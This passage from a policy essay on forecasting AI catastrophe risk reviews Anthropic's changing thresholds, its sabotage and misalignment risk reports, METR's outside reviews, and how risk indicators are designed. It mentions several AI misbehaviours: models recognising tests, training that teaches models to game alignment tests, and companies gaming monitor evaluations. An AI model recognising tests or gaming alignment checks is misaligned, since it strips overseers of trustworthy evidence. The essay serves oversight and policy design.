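Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again on 8 July, a week before the date METR examined. The July change clarified that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if progress without AI would have fallen from 15 points a year to 7, but AI keeps it at 15, AI has roughly doubled the pace, but the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic has a fair argument for this, since steady progress does not signal runaway acceleration, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It lists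 its changes publicly, but to keep its assessments comparable, it should also say whether its models have met each earlier version of the threshold.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from the company's models acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company rated a similar risk as "low". Because neither rating is a number, readers cannot tell whether the estimate doubled or rose tenfold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does list ways the assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

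Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

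If limited ability is the main reason for a low rating, the rating should change as soon as abilities do. Anthropic could therefore name in advance the abilities that would raise the rating from "low" to the next level.

METR (2026) concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 edition of the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences, which is a good example of archiving vintages.

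The October review had a weaker basis. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team and cannot veto their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). It can still redact confidential information. Reviewing several companies at once also makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. METR did this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

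### Fixed rules in a fast-moving field

A procedure with fixed indicators may be out of date within months. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks and its best tests kept changing. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finding that frequent testing left staff too little time to improve the tests.

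How far a forecast falls behind depends on how fast the risk grows. If the risk doubled every four months, it would be eight times a yearly forecast by the end of the year, but never more than 19% above a monthly one. The office could therefore check a few easily measured indicators monthly and review its method once a year. It should also be free to make unscheduled revisions, as long as it labels them as judgement and explains them. Anthropic has a similar rule, which requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed.

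It also helps to separate the rule for changing a forecast from the rule for acting on it. Anthropic's old pledge to pause was hard to keep partly because pausing would have been expensive. A forecaster that has to stop work whenever its estimate passes some level has a strong reason to keep the estimate just below that level, or to redefine the level. Publishing a higher number costs much less, so a company is more likely to keep a promise to do that.

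### When companies train for the test

Companies may learn to do well on an indicator without becoming safer. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment tests.

In the invented forecast, gaming the test would weaken a pass as evidence more than a failure. If the monitors had passed their test, the chance of weak safeguards would have fallen from 20% to 10%, before counting the break-ins. If companies could game the test so that weak safeguards passed 70% of the time instead of 40%, a pass would lower the chance only to 16%. A failure would still be strong evidence of weak safeguards, because few companies try to look worse than they are.

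The office could have outsiders design the test and keep its details secret until afterwards. It could give a reviewer a sealed copy of the details in January to prove that it did not choose them to suit the result. It should also include some indicators that are hard to fake, such as confirmed break-ins, though a company can fail to find or report a break-in.

More basically, Cotra worries that the study of how people could lose control of AI is so new that checking companies' claims may matter less than producing and publishing much more evidence. That is a good reason to treat the first indicators as provisional, but not to wait for better ones, because an office that scores poor indicators for two years will at least learn which ones to replace.

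### Decisions that don't depend on the exact number

Governments may not need an accurate risk forecast if they can choose policies that work across a wide range of risks. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. It is worth buying if the yearly risk is above 0.5%. All four figures in the invented forecast are above that, so the disagreement over 1.4% and 2.1% doesn't affect the decision.

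If the safeguard cost $3 billion, the break-even point would be 1.5%, in the middle of the office's figures. The government would then care a great deal whether companies repaired their monitors. It might still prefer a cheaper measure that it could expand quickly, because that would do less harm if the forecast were too high or too low.

Looking for robust decisions therefore reduces the need for precise forecasts but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to estimate how wide the range of plausible risks is. Forecasters usually make that range too narrow, as the EIA did with its energy cases. The office could publish the break-even point for each major decision next to its forecast, and put most of its effort into the estimates that might cross a break-even point.
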